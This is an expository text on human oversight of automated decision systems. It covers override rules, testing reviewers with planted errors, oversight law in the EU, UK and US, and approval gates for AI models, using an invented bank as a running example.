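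Hospitals often build their rules into software. When a doctor orders two drugs that interact dangerously, the system may show a warning that she can dismiss with a click, prompt her for a reason, or block the order with a "hard stop". Stricter controls change doctors' behaviour but can also cause harm. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a near-hard stop on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients.

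Hospitals need a fast way to override even a strict warning, with the review afterwards, because a patient may not be able to wait for a pharmacist to answer the phone. In a bank, an officer who wants to override can usually wait for a second signature.

The Australian Government's *Accountability*, part of its guidance on assessing AI projects, lists questions for public agencies. During design, an agency should consider whether the decision-maker will be able to "override or disregard decisions made by AI", for example because the output relies on biased data, and whether the system fits the discretion that the law gives the decision-maker. Once the system is running, the agency should consider what information the decision-maker needs and what records to keep of her reasoning. These are good questions to ask before buying software, because adding an override later may be expensive. But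 an agency could make sure that its staff can override the AI and still give them no idea when to do so.

### Free discretion, listed reasons or a cap

An organisation can leave overrides to people's judgement, restrict them to listed reasons or limit their number. The Alaska Department of Corrections has a pretrial policy that leaves them almost entirely to judgement. The risk score is one of at least twelve factors, alongside family ties, employment and the strength of the evidence. A judge who gives the score little weight is not breaking a rule, so there is little to monitor. Listed reasons make decisions easier to compare, but a list never covers everything.

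Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, analyse how someone should use a limited number of overrides. In their model, a caseworker has *K* overrides to spend over *T* periods. In each period she sees how much good an override would do, which they call Δ, and either uses one or saves it. Let *V*(*t*, *k*) be the total benefit she can expect with *t* periods and *k* overrides left. With *t* periods left, including the current one, she should override when

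Δ ≥ *V*(*t* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1).

The right-hand side is the value of keeping one more override for later.

Suppose an officer at the invented bank has one override and two files left. In half of all files, overriding gains nothing. In the other half, it gains €500 nine times in ten and €9,000 one time in ten. The average gain over all files is €675, so she should pass up a €500 gain on the first file and save the override for the last. With three files left, an override saved past the first file is worth about €1,090, so she should use it on the first file only if the gain is larger than that.

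Now suppose every worthwhile override gains exactly €1,350. The average over all files is still €675, but she should use the override at the first opportunity, however many files are left, because no later file can offer a larger gain. Multiplying all the gains by ten would change none of these choices. Pokharel and colleagues generalize this result, proving that for a broad class of distributions, how often the ideal caseworker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their size. Rare but very large gains are a reason to save overrides.

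Pokharel and colleagues compare the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers had no algorithm, so the researchers trained a small decision tree to predict the usual placement and counted departures from it as overrides. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds of a caseworker choosing a shelter over the predicted transitional housing were 19% lower. The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. That might mean caseworkers used up their discretion early in the week, but the researchers say harder cases may build up over the weekend.

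This shows that discretion varies with available places, which other theories would also predict, but it doesn't test a formal cap on overrides. The model can't justify a cap either, because its caseworker always knows exactly what an override would gain and so never does better with fewer overrides. The case for a cap depends on people often being wrong. Even then, as the bail study showed, a cap would restrain the better judges along with the weaker ones.

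A cap would also be hard to defend to an applicant. An officer who had used her last override on the 25th would have to confirm a refusal on the 26th even if she knew it was wrong. It would be better to have someone review the files when the override rate is unusually high or low.

### A specimen rule for the invented bank

The following rule is invented, like the bank. It uses listed reasons with an open category and has no cap.

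1. **Authority.** A loan officer may override a refusal on a loan of up to €20,000. For a larger loan, a senior loan officer must also agree. The dashboard supervisor may stop any automatic approval and send it to an officer.
2. **Required review.** The software must send an application to an officer, whatever the model's estimate, if the stated income differs from the payslips by more than 20% or the repayment history is missing.
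3. **Permitted reasons.** An officer may override because of a wrong or missing input, a documented fact that the model does not use, or an exception that the head of lending has published. She may also choose "other" and explain why. An officer who only has a suspicion may hold the file for two working days to look for evidence.
4. **Forbidden reasons.** Officers must not rely on a legally protected characteristic or a substitute for one, on sympathy, on sales targets or on disagreement with the 10% line.
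5. **Record.** For an override, the officer records the model's estimate, the reason and the supporting document. For a confirmed refusal, she records the strongest fact in the applicant's favour.
6. **Time.** The bank gives officers at least ten minutes per refusal and sets no target for agreement.
7. **Escalation.** If two officers disagree, the head of lending decides within two working days. No letter goes out before then.
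8. **Suspension.** Any officer who suspects a fault affecting many applications may halt the system. Five overrides in a day for the same data error halt it automatically. Only the head of lending may restart it, after a written report on the cause.
9. **Protection.** The bank judges overrides and confirmations by what the officer knew and recorded at the time. A later default is not, by itself, a mark against her.

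The eighth item gives a junior employee the power to delay about 350 approvals a day. That is a drawback, but the bank can pay out a sound loan a day late, whereas it can't easily recover a day's worth of bad ones. The sixth item is there because of the naviHealth allegations. A target for agreement with the AI could make the rest of the rule ineffective.

### Why an agreement rate is not enough

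Once a rule is in force, organisations can most easily measure how often people agree with the machine. Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, which the EDPS cites, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but raises doubts about whether the officers exercised independent judgement. As with the loan officers who confirmed 98% of refusals, the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell whether they did.

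Some algebra shows why. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right outputs that she overrides by mistake. Her override rate is

*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The organisation sees only the overall override rate, so it can't tell whether the overrides were right. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer can reach a 5% override rate by correcting every error and nothing else, or by overriding one file in twenty at random.

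The override rate depends on which decisions the organisation counts. If officers at the invented bank overturn 125 of the 2,500 clear refusals, they override 5% of the refusals they read but only 1.25% of all 10,000 applications. A report should give the rate for each kind of decision, since an overall figure can hide that nobody questions approvals.

### Planting errors to see who notices

The bank can learn more by giving reviewers some outputs that it knows are wrong. Suppose two officers each agree with the model on 95% of ordinary refusals. Over several months, the bank mixes 40 wrong refusals into each officer's work. Officer A catches 30 and Officer B catches 4.

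The last three rows of the table show the estimated results of this for 800 ordinary refusals, of which 40 are wrong, assuming that real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 95% | 95% |
| Planted errors caught, out of 40 | 30 | 4 |
| Real errors caught, out of 40 | 30 | 4 |
| Correct refusals overturned | 10 | 36 |
| Errors left | 20 | 72 |

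Officer A halves the model's 40 errors, while Officer B nearly doubles them. Forty planted cases are enough to tell the two apart, because the 95% range for the share of errors caught is about 60% to 86% for Officer A and 4% to 23% for Officer B. The bank also needs the agreement rate, because an officer could catch every planted error by overriding the model every time.

The EDPS describes an airport security system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she caught or missed each one. The EDPS recommends similar checks for people who oversee automated decisions, because attention fades when real errors are rare. The immediate feedback could also help loan officers, who otherwise learn very slowly whether they were right.

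Staff may learn to spot planted errors, for instance because the addresses look invented or the same type of mistake keeps coming up. They would then score well on the test while missing real errors. The bank could make the fakes harder to spot by using old files in which it later found a mistake, including refusals that applicants overturned on appeal, with the names and dates changed. But a test built from mistakes the bank has already found gives little evidence of whether staff would catch mistakes that no one there has thought of.

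Planting too many errors would also distort the result. If Officer B reads 500 refusals a month, 40 planted errors would make up 8% of her work and might keep her unusually alert. Ten a month would be closer to normal, but the bank would need four months to collect 40 results.

The bank must also remove each planted file before it triggers a letter or payment. It should tell officers that it runs tests, though not when, because officers who discover secret tests may see them as traps. If the bank uses the first results to punish people, it can expect more defensive overrides and fewer honest reports of problems. Officer B may have had too little time or a confusing screen, so the bank should check both before it blames her.

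### Checking ordinary decisions

Planted cases measure attention, but the bank also needs to know how real applications turn out. The usual method is to review a sample. A random sample of all refusals would contain few overrides, so the bank should sample overrides and agreements separately. The reviewers should not see what the officer decided.

Suppose the credit-quality team reviews 50 of the month's 125 overrides and finds 20 wrong (40%), then reviews 150 of the 2,375 agreements and finds 6 wrong (4%). Scaled up to the whole month, that is about 50 wrong overrides and 95 wrong refusals that officers confirmed. Agreements account for more of the wrong decisions even though their error rate is ten times lower, and a bank that reviewed only overrides would miss this. The estimate of 95 is rough, since six errors in 150 files are compatible with about 45 to 200 in the month.

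The EDPS notes that sampling finds harm only after it has happened, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn of an error. It suggests reviewing more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, sampling across different groups of people, and using the findings to change the system and the training. Complaints and appeals can add facts that neither the officer nor the reviewer had.

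When an override leads to a loan, the bank can eventually see whether the borrower repaid. The OCC suggests comparing these loans with those that only just passed the cut-off, which at the invented bank are loans to applicants whom the model put slightly below 10%. If the overridden loans default much more often, the officers' extra information probably doesn't help them much in judging who will repay. The FDIC also says a bank should be careful about removing the label from an exception once the original problem has gone, because that can spoil the comparison.

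Confirmed refusals are harder to check because no loan exists. Banks often estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, a method known as reject inference. The FDIC says that lending to these applicants just to improve a model would be too expensive and potentially harmful. The expense looks manageable on a small scale. By the invented bank's earlier figures, a loan to someone with a 20% risk of default loses €1,000 on average, so 50 randomly chosen loans of this kind would cost about €50,000. The harm is a stronger objection, because around ten of those borrowers would end up with a debt they couldn't repay.

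An easier check is to hide the model's recommendation on a random sample of files until the officer has recorded her own decision. The EDPS suggests that auditors consider this order, which some radiology departments already encourage. If officers agree with the model on 80% of files when they decide first and 95% when they see its recommendation first, the recommendation is changing their decisions on many files. The bank would still have to review those files to find out whether the decisions are better.

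### Designing for distrust

The EDPS wants regular external audits of human oversight that cover the people as well as the software. Auditors would look at how heavily staff depend on the system, whether the screen helps them or wears them out with alerts, and whether managers welcome disagreement.

It also presents a broader proposal by Johann Laux, who borrows the idea of "institutionalised distrust" from democratic theory. Democracies earn trust partly by assuming that officials may fail or act in their own interest and building in checks against this. Laux applies this to human overseers through six principles. Organisations should justify their use of an automated system in detail. Overseers should serve limited terms or rotate, decide together with others and have narrow powers. People should be able to challenge the oversight in court. Organisations should publish how the oversight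 works and how well it performed in tests.

At the invented bank, rotation would keep a senior officer from reviewing the same colleague's files for years, and publication would mean telling the board, and perhaps customers, how many planted errors the officers caught. Courts and narrow powers matter more for a public agency because its clients can't switch to another provider.

Laux acknowledges that these measures can't remove all risk from AI systems. The EDPS cites research suggesting that the measures may fail where the organisation's norms are biased, since several people who share a bias can approve the same unfair decision. Adding reviewers from the same department would not solve this problem. An outside auditor could plant the test files and choose the samples, so that neither the officers nor their managers would know which cases were being checked.

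## What the law requires of the human role

The invented bank can choose most of its override rules, but some laws set conditions on them. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems and the people who oversee them. Data protection law, which is older, focuses on the people a decision affects and gives them extra rights if no human took a real part in making it. The United States has no general federal law of either kind, so a company's duties depend largely on the state.

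### What the AI Act expects of overseers

The AI Act became law in August 2024. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which are either parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems for uses listed in an annex, including hiring, policing and assessing creditworthiness. That list would cover the hypothetical bank's scoring model.

Article 14 mostly binds the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. So the Act treats overriding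 one output and stopping the whole system as separate powers, as the EDPS does.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each output. The supervisor who watches the bank's 7,000 approvals on a dashboard could satisfy the article, even though she has little time to check each one. The requirement about awareness of automation bias is also modest, since a provider might meet it with a page in the manual. A loan officer with three minutes per file can be aware of the bias and still have no time to check.

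The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. But Article 14 doesn't require either person to judge the images before seeing the machine's suggestion, so both might accept the same false match. The two-person check also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, even though a false match in those areas could get someone arrested or turned back at a border.

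The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Together, the two articles cover most of what Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs, except intentions that fit the job. Neither article mentions targets or penalties. A company that marked employees down for overriding the AI could argue that it had trained and authorised them as the Act requires. A regulator could reply that authority is worth little if using it costs an employee her bonus, but the text doesn't settle the argument.

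If a deployer has reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and promptly tell the provider and the authorities. The deployer must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, which would let refused applicants know that AI played a part in a decision they may want to challenge.

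Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months would be too short for the invented bank to learn much about its overrides, because borrowers may take a year or more to default. Banks keep these logs, and monitor the system, under the financial rules that already govern them.

### Later start dates, and a gap for older systems

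The duties in Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national arrangements for checking systems as the reason.

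A high-risk system already on the market or in use before the start date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The invented bank could therefore keep its present model after December 2027 without coming under either article, provided the design stays much the same. This gives companies a reason to keep old models. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities don't get the same indefinite exemption and must comply by 2 August 2030.

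The 2026 regulation also softened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they must take measures to support that understanding. Article 26 sets a more specific training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems.

### When a human's part is too small to count

Until December 2027, the EU law most relevant to the bank's loan decisions is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

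An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, reports that European regulators' 2017 guidelines call for meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". If the bank's officers approve the 3,000 refusals without properly reviewing them, they remain automated decisions in law. The regulators also read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects, though the European Commission has since tried to change that reading.

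Sometimes one organisation produces the score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German company, sells credit scores to lenders and other businesses. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in case C-634/21, concerns a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

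The EU court didn't accept that this put SCHUFA outside Article 22. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it grants, refuses or ends a contract. The German court that referred the case had pointed out that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't because it didn't have the information. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the passage in which the EU court agreed that this would leave a gap in people's protection.

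The ruling doesn't ban credit scoring, but an agency whose customers rely strongly on its scores needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. The ruling doesn't define "strongly" as a percentage. In the SCHUFA case, a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The invented bank's officers confirm 98% of recommended refusals, which sounds similar. That rate alone doesn't show how carefully they review the files, so the bank's best defence would be records of what the officers checked and what they did when the model was wrong.

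Rijo also describes a February 2025 ruling, C-203/22, that makes it harder for companies to withhold explanations by citing trade secrets. Companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. If they believe an explanation would reveal a trade secret, they must submit that claim to an authority or a court instead of simply refusing to answer.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making automated decisions about its taxi drivers and telling them too little about those decisions. Uber has appealed. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says the case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently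 closed accounts whose ratings stayed low. The Dutch authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). On that view, the decision to close an account is still automated if a human considers it only when the driver complains afterward.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

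The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but rewrote its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, UK organisations have been allowed to automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits when the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

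The new rules apply if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Act put the same test into the law for police and other law enforcement bodies. That version, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), covers only decisions with adverse effects.

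The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained the test in its draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* Under the guidance, a reviewer should actually assess the decision, be able to influence the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also take the relevant data into account and be trained to understand the system's logic and limits. The review has to happen before the organisation applies the decision to the person, and the organisation should keep a record of the review.

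The ICO expects a person to be involved in every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either.

If the invented bank were in the UK, its 7,000 approvals would therefore almost certainly count as automated. The bank's model evaluates each applicant's personal information, and the ICO treats that as a decision by the system, even though the head of lending chose the 10% line. By contrast, the ICO accepts that software sometimes only applies a rule that a person has already set, as when a shop decides in advance which payment cards it takes. The head of lending can be accountable for all 7,000 approvals even if no human was meaningfully involved in any of them.

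The bank could keep the approvals automatic if it provided the safeguards, which include human intervention when an applicant asks for it. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, distinguishes intervention from human involvement. Involvement comes before the decision and helps determine whether the rules apply, while intervention comes after an automated decision and lets the person challenge it.

The bank would have to show that its officers meet the ICO's criteria on each of the 3,000 refusals. The ten minutes per file and the line they write about the strongest fact in the applicant's favour would both help. In 2019 the ICO also said that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding, according to the Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The five criteria in the 2026 draft don't include this, which is unfortunate given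 what happened to the Polish counsellors.

The guidance is not final. The Information Commission took over from the ICO on 30 September 2026, and on 13 November its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice. The code will carry more weight than ordinary guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

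The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so clearer rules would be useful. The ICO has also told employers that recruitment needs more safeguards than they seem to have in place, in a statement quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

### State and federal rules in the United States

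California's privacy regulator completed rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved them that September, and Rijo reports that the duties start on 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human in significant decisions, including those about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare.

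A decision falls outside these duties if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must notify people in advance, explain on request how it used the technology, and in many cases let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

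California's rules will affect fewer bank loans than the list of covered decisions suggests. The state's privacy statute exempts personal information subject to the main federal law on financial privacy, so much of what a bank knows about a loan applicant is outside the rules.

As first passed, Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, set rules for companies that used a high-risk AI system to refuse someone a job or an important service such as a loan. The company had to give reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The law focused on what happens after a refusal and included little about who reviews a decision beforehand. In August 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. Colorado politicians have argued about rewriting the law since it passed, so a company should check the current statute before relying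 on the 2024 wording or the June 2026 start date.

Federal agencies follow a White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, let people affected by a decision get a timely human review and appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place and must stop using high-impact systems that don't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. Because the memorandum isn't a statute, a later administration could withdraw it without asking Congress.

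| Rules | Who must be able to override | What makes the review real | Who carries the duty | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The people assigned to oversee a high-risk system | Competence, training, authority and support | Provider for the design, deployer for the people | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person who intervenes when someone contests an automated decision | More than a token review, according to regulators | The organisation that decides, or whose score others strongly rely on | 25 May 2018 |
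| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A reviewer before the decision, or a person who intervenes afterwards | Draft guidance: a trained reviewer with discretion assesses every case in time to change it | The organisation that decides | 5 February 2026 |
| California's rules | A reviewer before the decision, or a person who hears an appeal | Understanding the output, analysing it with other information, and authority to change the decision | The business that uses the technology | 1 January 2027 |
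| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Agency staff who oversee the system or hear an appeal | Training and oversight suited to the use | The agency | April 2026 |

### No law says when to override

All these rules give someone the power to reject an output, but none specifies when to do so. A loan officer who thinks a recommended refusal is 60% likely to be wrong would comply with Article 14, the UK's draft guidance and California's rules whether she reversed it or let it stand. The right choice depends on how bad a wrong refusal is compared with a wrong approval. Under the AI Act, oversight should reduce risks to fundamental rights, which suggests that harm to the applicant must carry some weight, but the Act doesn't specify how much.

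The rules also don't require overrides to be right. Officers A and B performed very differently on the planted errors, but both could be trained, have full authority and read every file. A regulator might find that both were meaningfully involved, even though Officer B was making the bank's decisions worse.

The legal texts also don't set a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. The laws cover very different decisions, and a fixed ten minutes would be far too long for some and far too short for others. But without such limits, an organisation can assign one person more cases than she can handle and leave a court to decide later whether she really reviewed them.

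These laws are also in some tension with the evidence on dividing decisions. A bank that gave people only the uncertain cases, as the best policy in the fact-checking experiment did, would leave most of its decisions automated. UK law allows that with safeguards, while the GDPR allows it only under one of its exceptions. The bank could instead have an officer review every remaining file, but that might make the decisions less accurate. Besides promoting accuracy, data protection law gives people a chance to be heard. A good hearing for applicants who object may serve that purpose better than a quick look at every file.

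### Whether oversight duties protect bad systems

Ben Green reviewed 41 oversight policies and argues from them that such policies help agencies and vendors defend flawed algorithms. An agency can adopt a controversial tool that it would otherwise have struggled to defend by promising that a person will oversee it. The vendor can say that the tool only advises, and the agency can say that a person decides. Green thinks that person mostly can't fulfil the responsibility this leaves her with.

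Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all before they adopt it, and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, says more bluntly of Article 14 that there is no evidence that oversight works. This goes too far, given the results for the child-welfare hotline workers and the best bail judges.

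Defenders of oversight duties have several replies. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites the OECD's view that oversight can address risks from misuse and from use outside a system's intended purpose. Tests before deployment can easily miss these risks because they arise in places the provider never sees. Laux shares Green's doubts about overseers but would respond with institutional checks on them. Without an oversight duty, an agency might keep the same flawed tool and give nobody the power to reject its output.

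The wording of the AI Act also addresses part of Green's argument. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but providers must still meet the Act's other requirements for those systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after they have done so.

Green's argument is more convincing against rules that remove other protections when a human is involved. Under the GDPR, UK law and California's rules, a company can avoid the duties that come with automated decisions by adding a reviewer who counts as meaningfully involved. This gives companies a reason to add a reviewer who only appears to be. Regulators try to prevent this by defining involvement strictly, but they mostly check whether the reviewer has the training, authority and time to act, not whether she catches mistakes.

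Green and the defenders could probably agree that organisations should have to test their overseers, for example with planted errors, before relying on them. The AI Act comes closest to this by requiring that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but it doesn't specify how to measure effectiveness.

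## Approving an AI system and naming who answers for it

Even a careful reviewer can do little about a system that her organisation should never have switched on. Someone has to decide beforehand whether to use the system and on what conditions, and someone must be able to stop it later. Many organisations do this with approval gates, which are points where an AI project may not continue until a named person or body agrees.

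### One model from proposal to retirement

Suppose the hypothetical bank has not yet bought its scoring model, and the head of lending wants to. The software company has decided the model is fit to sell, but the bank must decide whether it is fit for the bank's own applicants. The bank's risk team and a separate testing team both report to the chief risk officer.

| Gate | Who decides | Evidence | What goes wrong without it |
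|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Chief executive | Errors and costs of the present method, options without AI | The bank can't tell later whether the model improved anything |
| Inventory entry | Risk team | Purpose, supplier, version, data, users | Nobody knows where a faulty model is running |
| Risk rating | Risk team | Harm from errors, complexity, how far the bank relies on the output | Loan decisions get no more testing than a spelling checker |
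| Naming the owner | Chief executive | Whether the person controls the threshold, staff and budget | Complaints go from desk to desk |
| Independent testing | Head of testing, on whether the tests are complete | Results on past loans that the supplier never saw | The bank relies on the supplier's own figures |
| Approval with conditions | Chief risk officer | Test report and the head of lending's reply | The model goes live because nobody objected |
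| Limited launch | Chief risk officer, on whether to extend it | Results from a tenth of applications | A fault reaches every applicant at once |
| Fresh approval | Chief risk officer | Old and new versions compared on the same files | The approval covers a model that the bank no longer runs |
| Suspension | Any loan officer can stop it; the head of lending restarts it | A suspected fault to stop, a written report to restart | Staff correct the same error file by file |
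| Retirement | Head of lending | A list of everything that still uses the output | Old software keeps running unnoticed |

The proposal needs to include a count of the old method's mistakes. The model makes 800 wrong decisions a month when it acts alone, and the bank can't judge the purchase by that figure without a baseline. Ben Green demands that agencies justify using an algorithm at all. That justification also belongs at the approval stage, because an organisation that has already paid for software is less likely to reject it.

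An inventory should list uses as well as software. If the marketing department starts using the default estimates to choose who receives an offer, that use needs its own entry, since nobody has tested the model for it. In its draft guidelines of November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed that firms keep a current inventory of their AI uses, systems and models. MAS also wanted firms to rate each use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it, according to *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird.

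Rating AI tools by risk saves a lot of work. If a bank has 200 tools and a full test takes 15 working days, testing them all takes 3,000 working days, or about a year's work for 14 people. If only 20 tools are high-risk and only those need the full test, testing takes 300 days. The head of lending shouldn't rate her own department's tools, because a low rating would save her time and money.

Firms also disagree about what should count as high-risk. The Artificial Intelligence Consortium brings UK financial regulators together with firms and outside experts. At its June 2026 meeting, members noted that firms often classify generative AI as high-risk, which can leave little room for lighter controls. One member questioned whether complexity alone should determine the classification, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

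A limited launch caps the damage from faults that the tests missed. Suppose the invented bank uses the new model on 1,000 applications a month for three months and keeps its old method for the rest. It makes about 2,100 loans with the model. If 15% of those borrowers default, the bank loses an average of €500 per loan, or about €1 million in total. It would have lost about €10.5 million if it had used the model for every application.

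Three months is too short to see most defaults, but the bank can count missed first payments. If 2% of borrowers normally miss theirs, the bank should expect about 42 among the 2,100, and anything from about 30 to 55 could be chance. A doubling to 84 would be too large to attribute to chance.

A system needs fresh approval when it changes because people go on trusting the old approval. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed flight, then extended it to low speeds and roughly quadrupled how far it could move the stabiliser in a single activation. The FAA group that decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the extension. Changes in staffing can be just as important. Cutting the crew from two people to one was enough to make Uber's test cars less safe, even without a software change.

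A deployer may also hear about a change too late. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members saying at the February meeting that suppliers often update their products at short notice and that firms may have little control over this. The invented bank could write a notice period into its contract and run each new version on 10,000 old applications. If 150 applicants move above the 10% line and 150 move below it, 300 people get a different answer even though the number of approvals stays the same.

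Someone other than the person who wants the update should decide whether it is material. The AI Act's exemption for older systems that stay much the same gives companies another reason to call changes minor.

Suspending a model requires a way to carry on without it. A full review takes half an hour, so the invented bank's five officers could handle only about 1,600 of the 10,000 monthly applications. The bank would need an older scoring method ready or have to stop lending to most applicants for a while. Stopping some systems also does harm. Consortium members gave the example of an AI kill switch that also impedes payments across the financial system.

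Retiring a system can also go wrong. In August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after a botched software update reactivated trading code that the firm had stopped using years before but left on its servers. This was ordinary automation, but a retired scoring model could cause similar problems if another program still uses its estimates. The bank must also keep enough of the old model to explain past refusals.

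### Separating builder, tester and approver

The people who build a model usually test it for the problems they thought of, and they have a reason to want it approved. Suppose the bank's testing team runs the supplier's model on 20,000 of the bank's past loans.

| Past borrowers | Loans | Defaults predicted | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| On temporary job contracts | 2,000 | 140 | 220 |
| All others | 18,000 | 900 | 828 |
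| Total | 20,000 | 1,040 | 1,048 |

The supplier could truthfully report that the model's total is within 1% of the real one. But the model underestimates the risk for people on temporary contracts, who default 11% of the time instead of the predicted 7%, a difference far too large to be chance. The bank would expect to earn €300 on each of these loans but would lose €100. An outsider who knows the bank's customers is more likely than the supplier to think of checking this group.

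The chief risk officer could approve the model on condition that the bank multiplies the model's estimates for temporary workers by 11/7 before comparing them with the 10% line. The testing team would have to check this correction on other loans, because it derived the figure from the loans in this test. The condition also needs a deadline after which the approval lapses, or the bank may launch the model and never make the correction. Even then, the test covers only people whom the old method accepted, so it reveals little about those the bank used to refuse.

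Testers shouldn't approve the model either. A tester who also has to think about the launch date and the expected profit may soften her report, and nobody reading it could tell. If the jobs are separate, the chief risk officer can still approve a model with a bad test result, but she has to record her reasons next to the result.

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, similarly treats it as best practice to separate the people who verify and validate a model from those who build it and those who use it. At the invented bank, that rules out the head of lending as well as the supplier.

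Separation causes delay, partly because few people have the skills to test AI. At three meetings the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025, participants said cautious risk functions may hold up AI projects. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records mixed views on whether that much caution was right.

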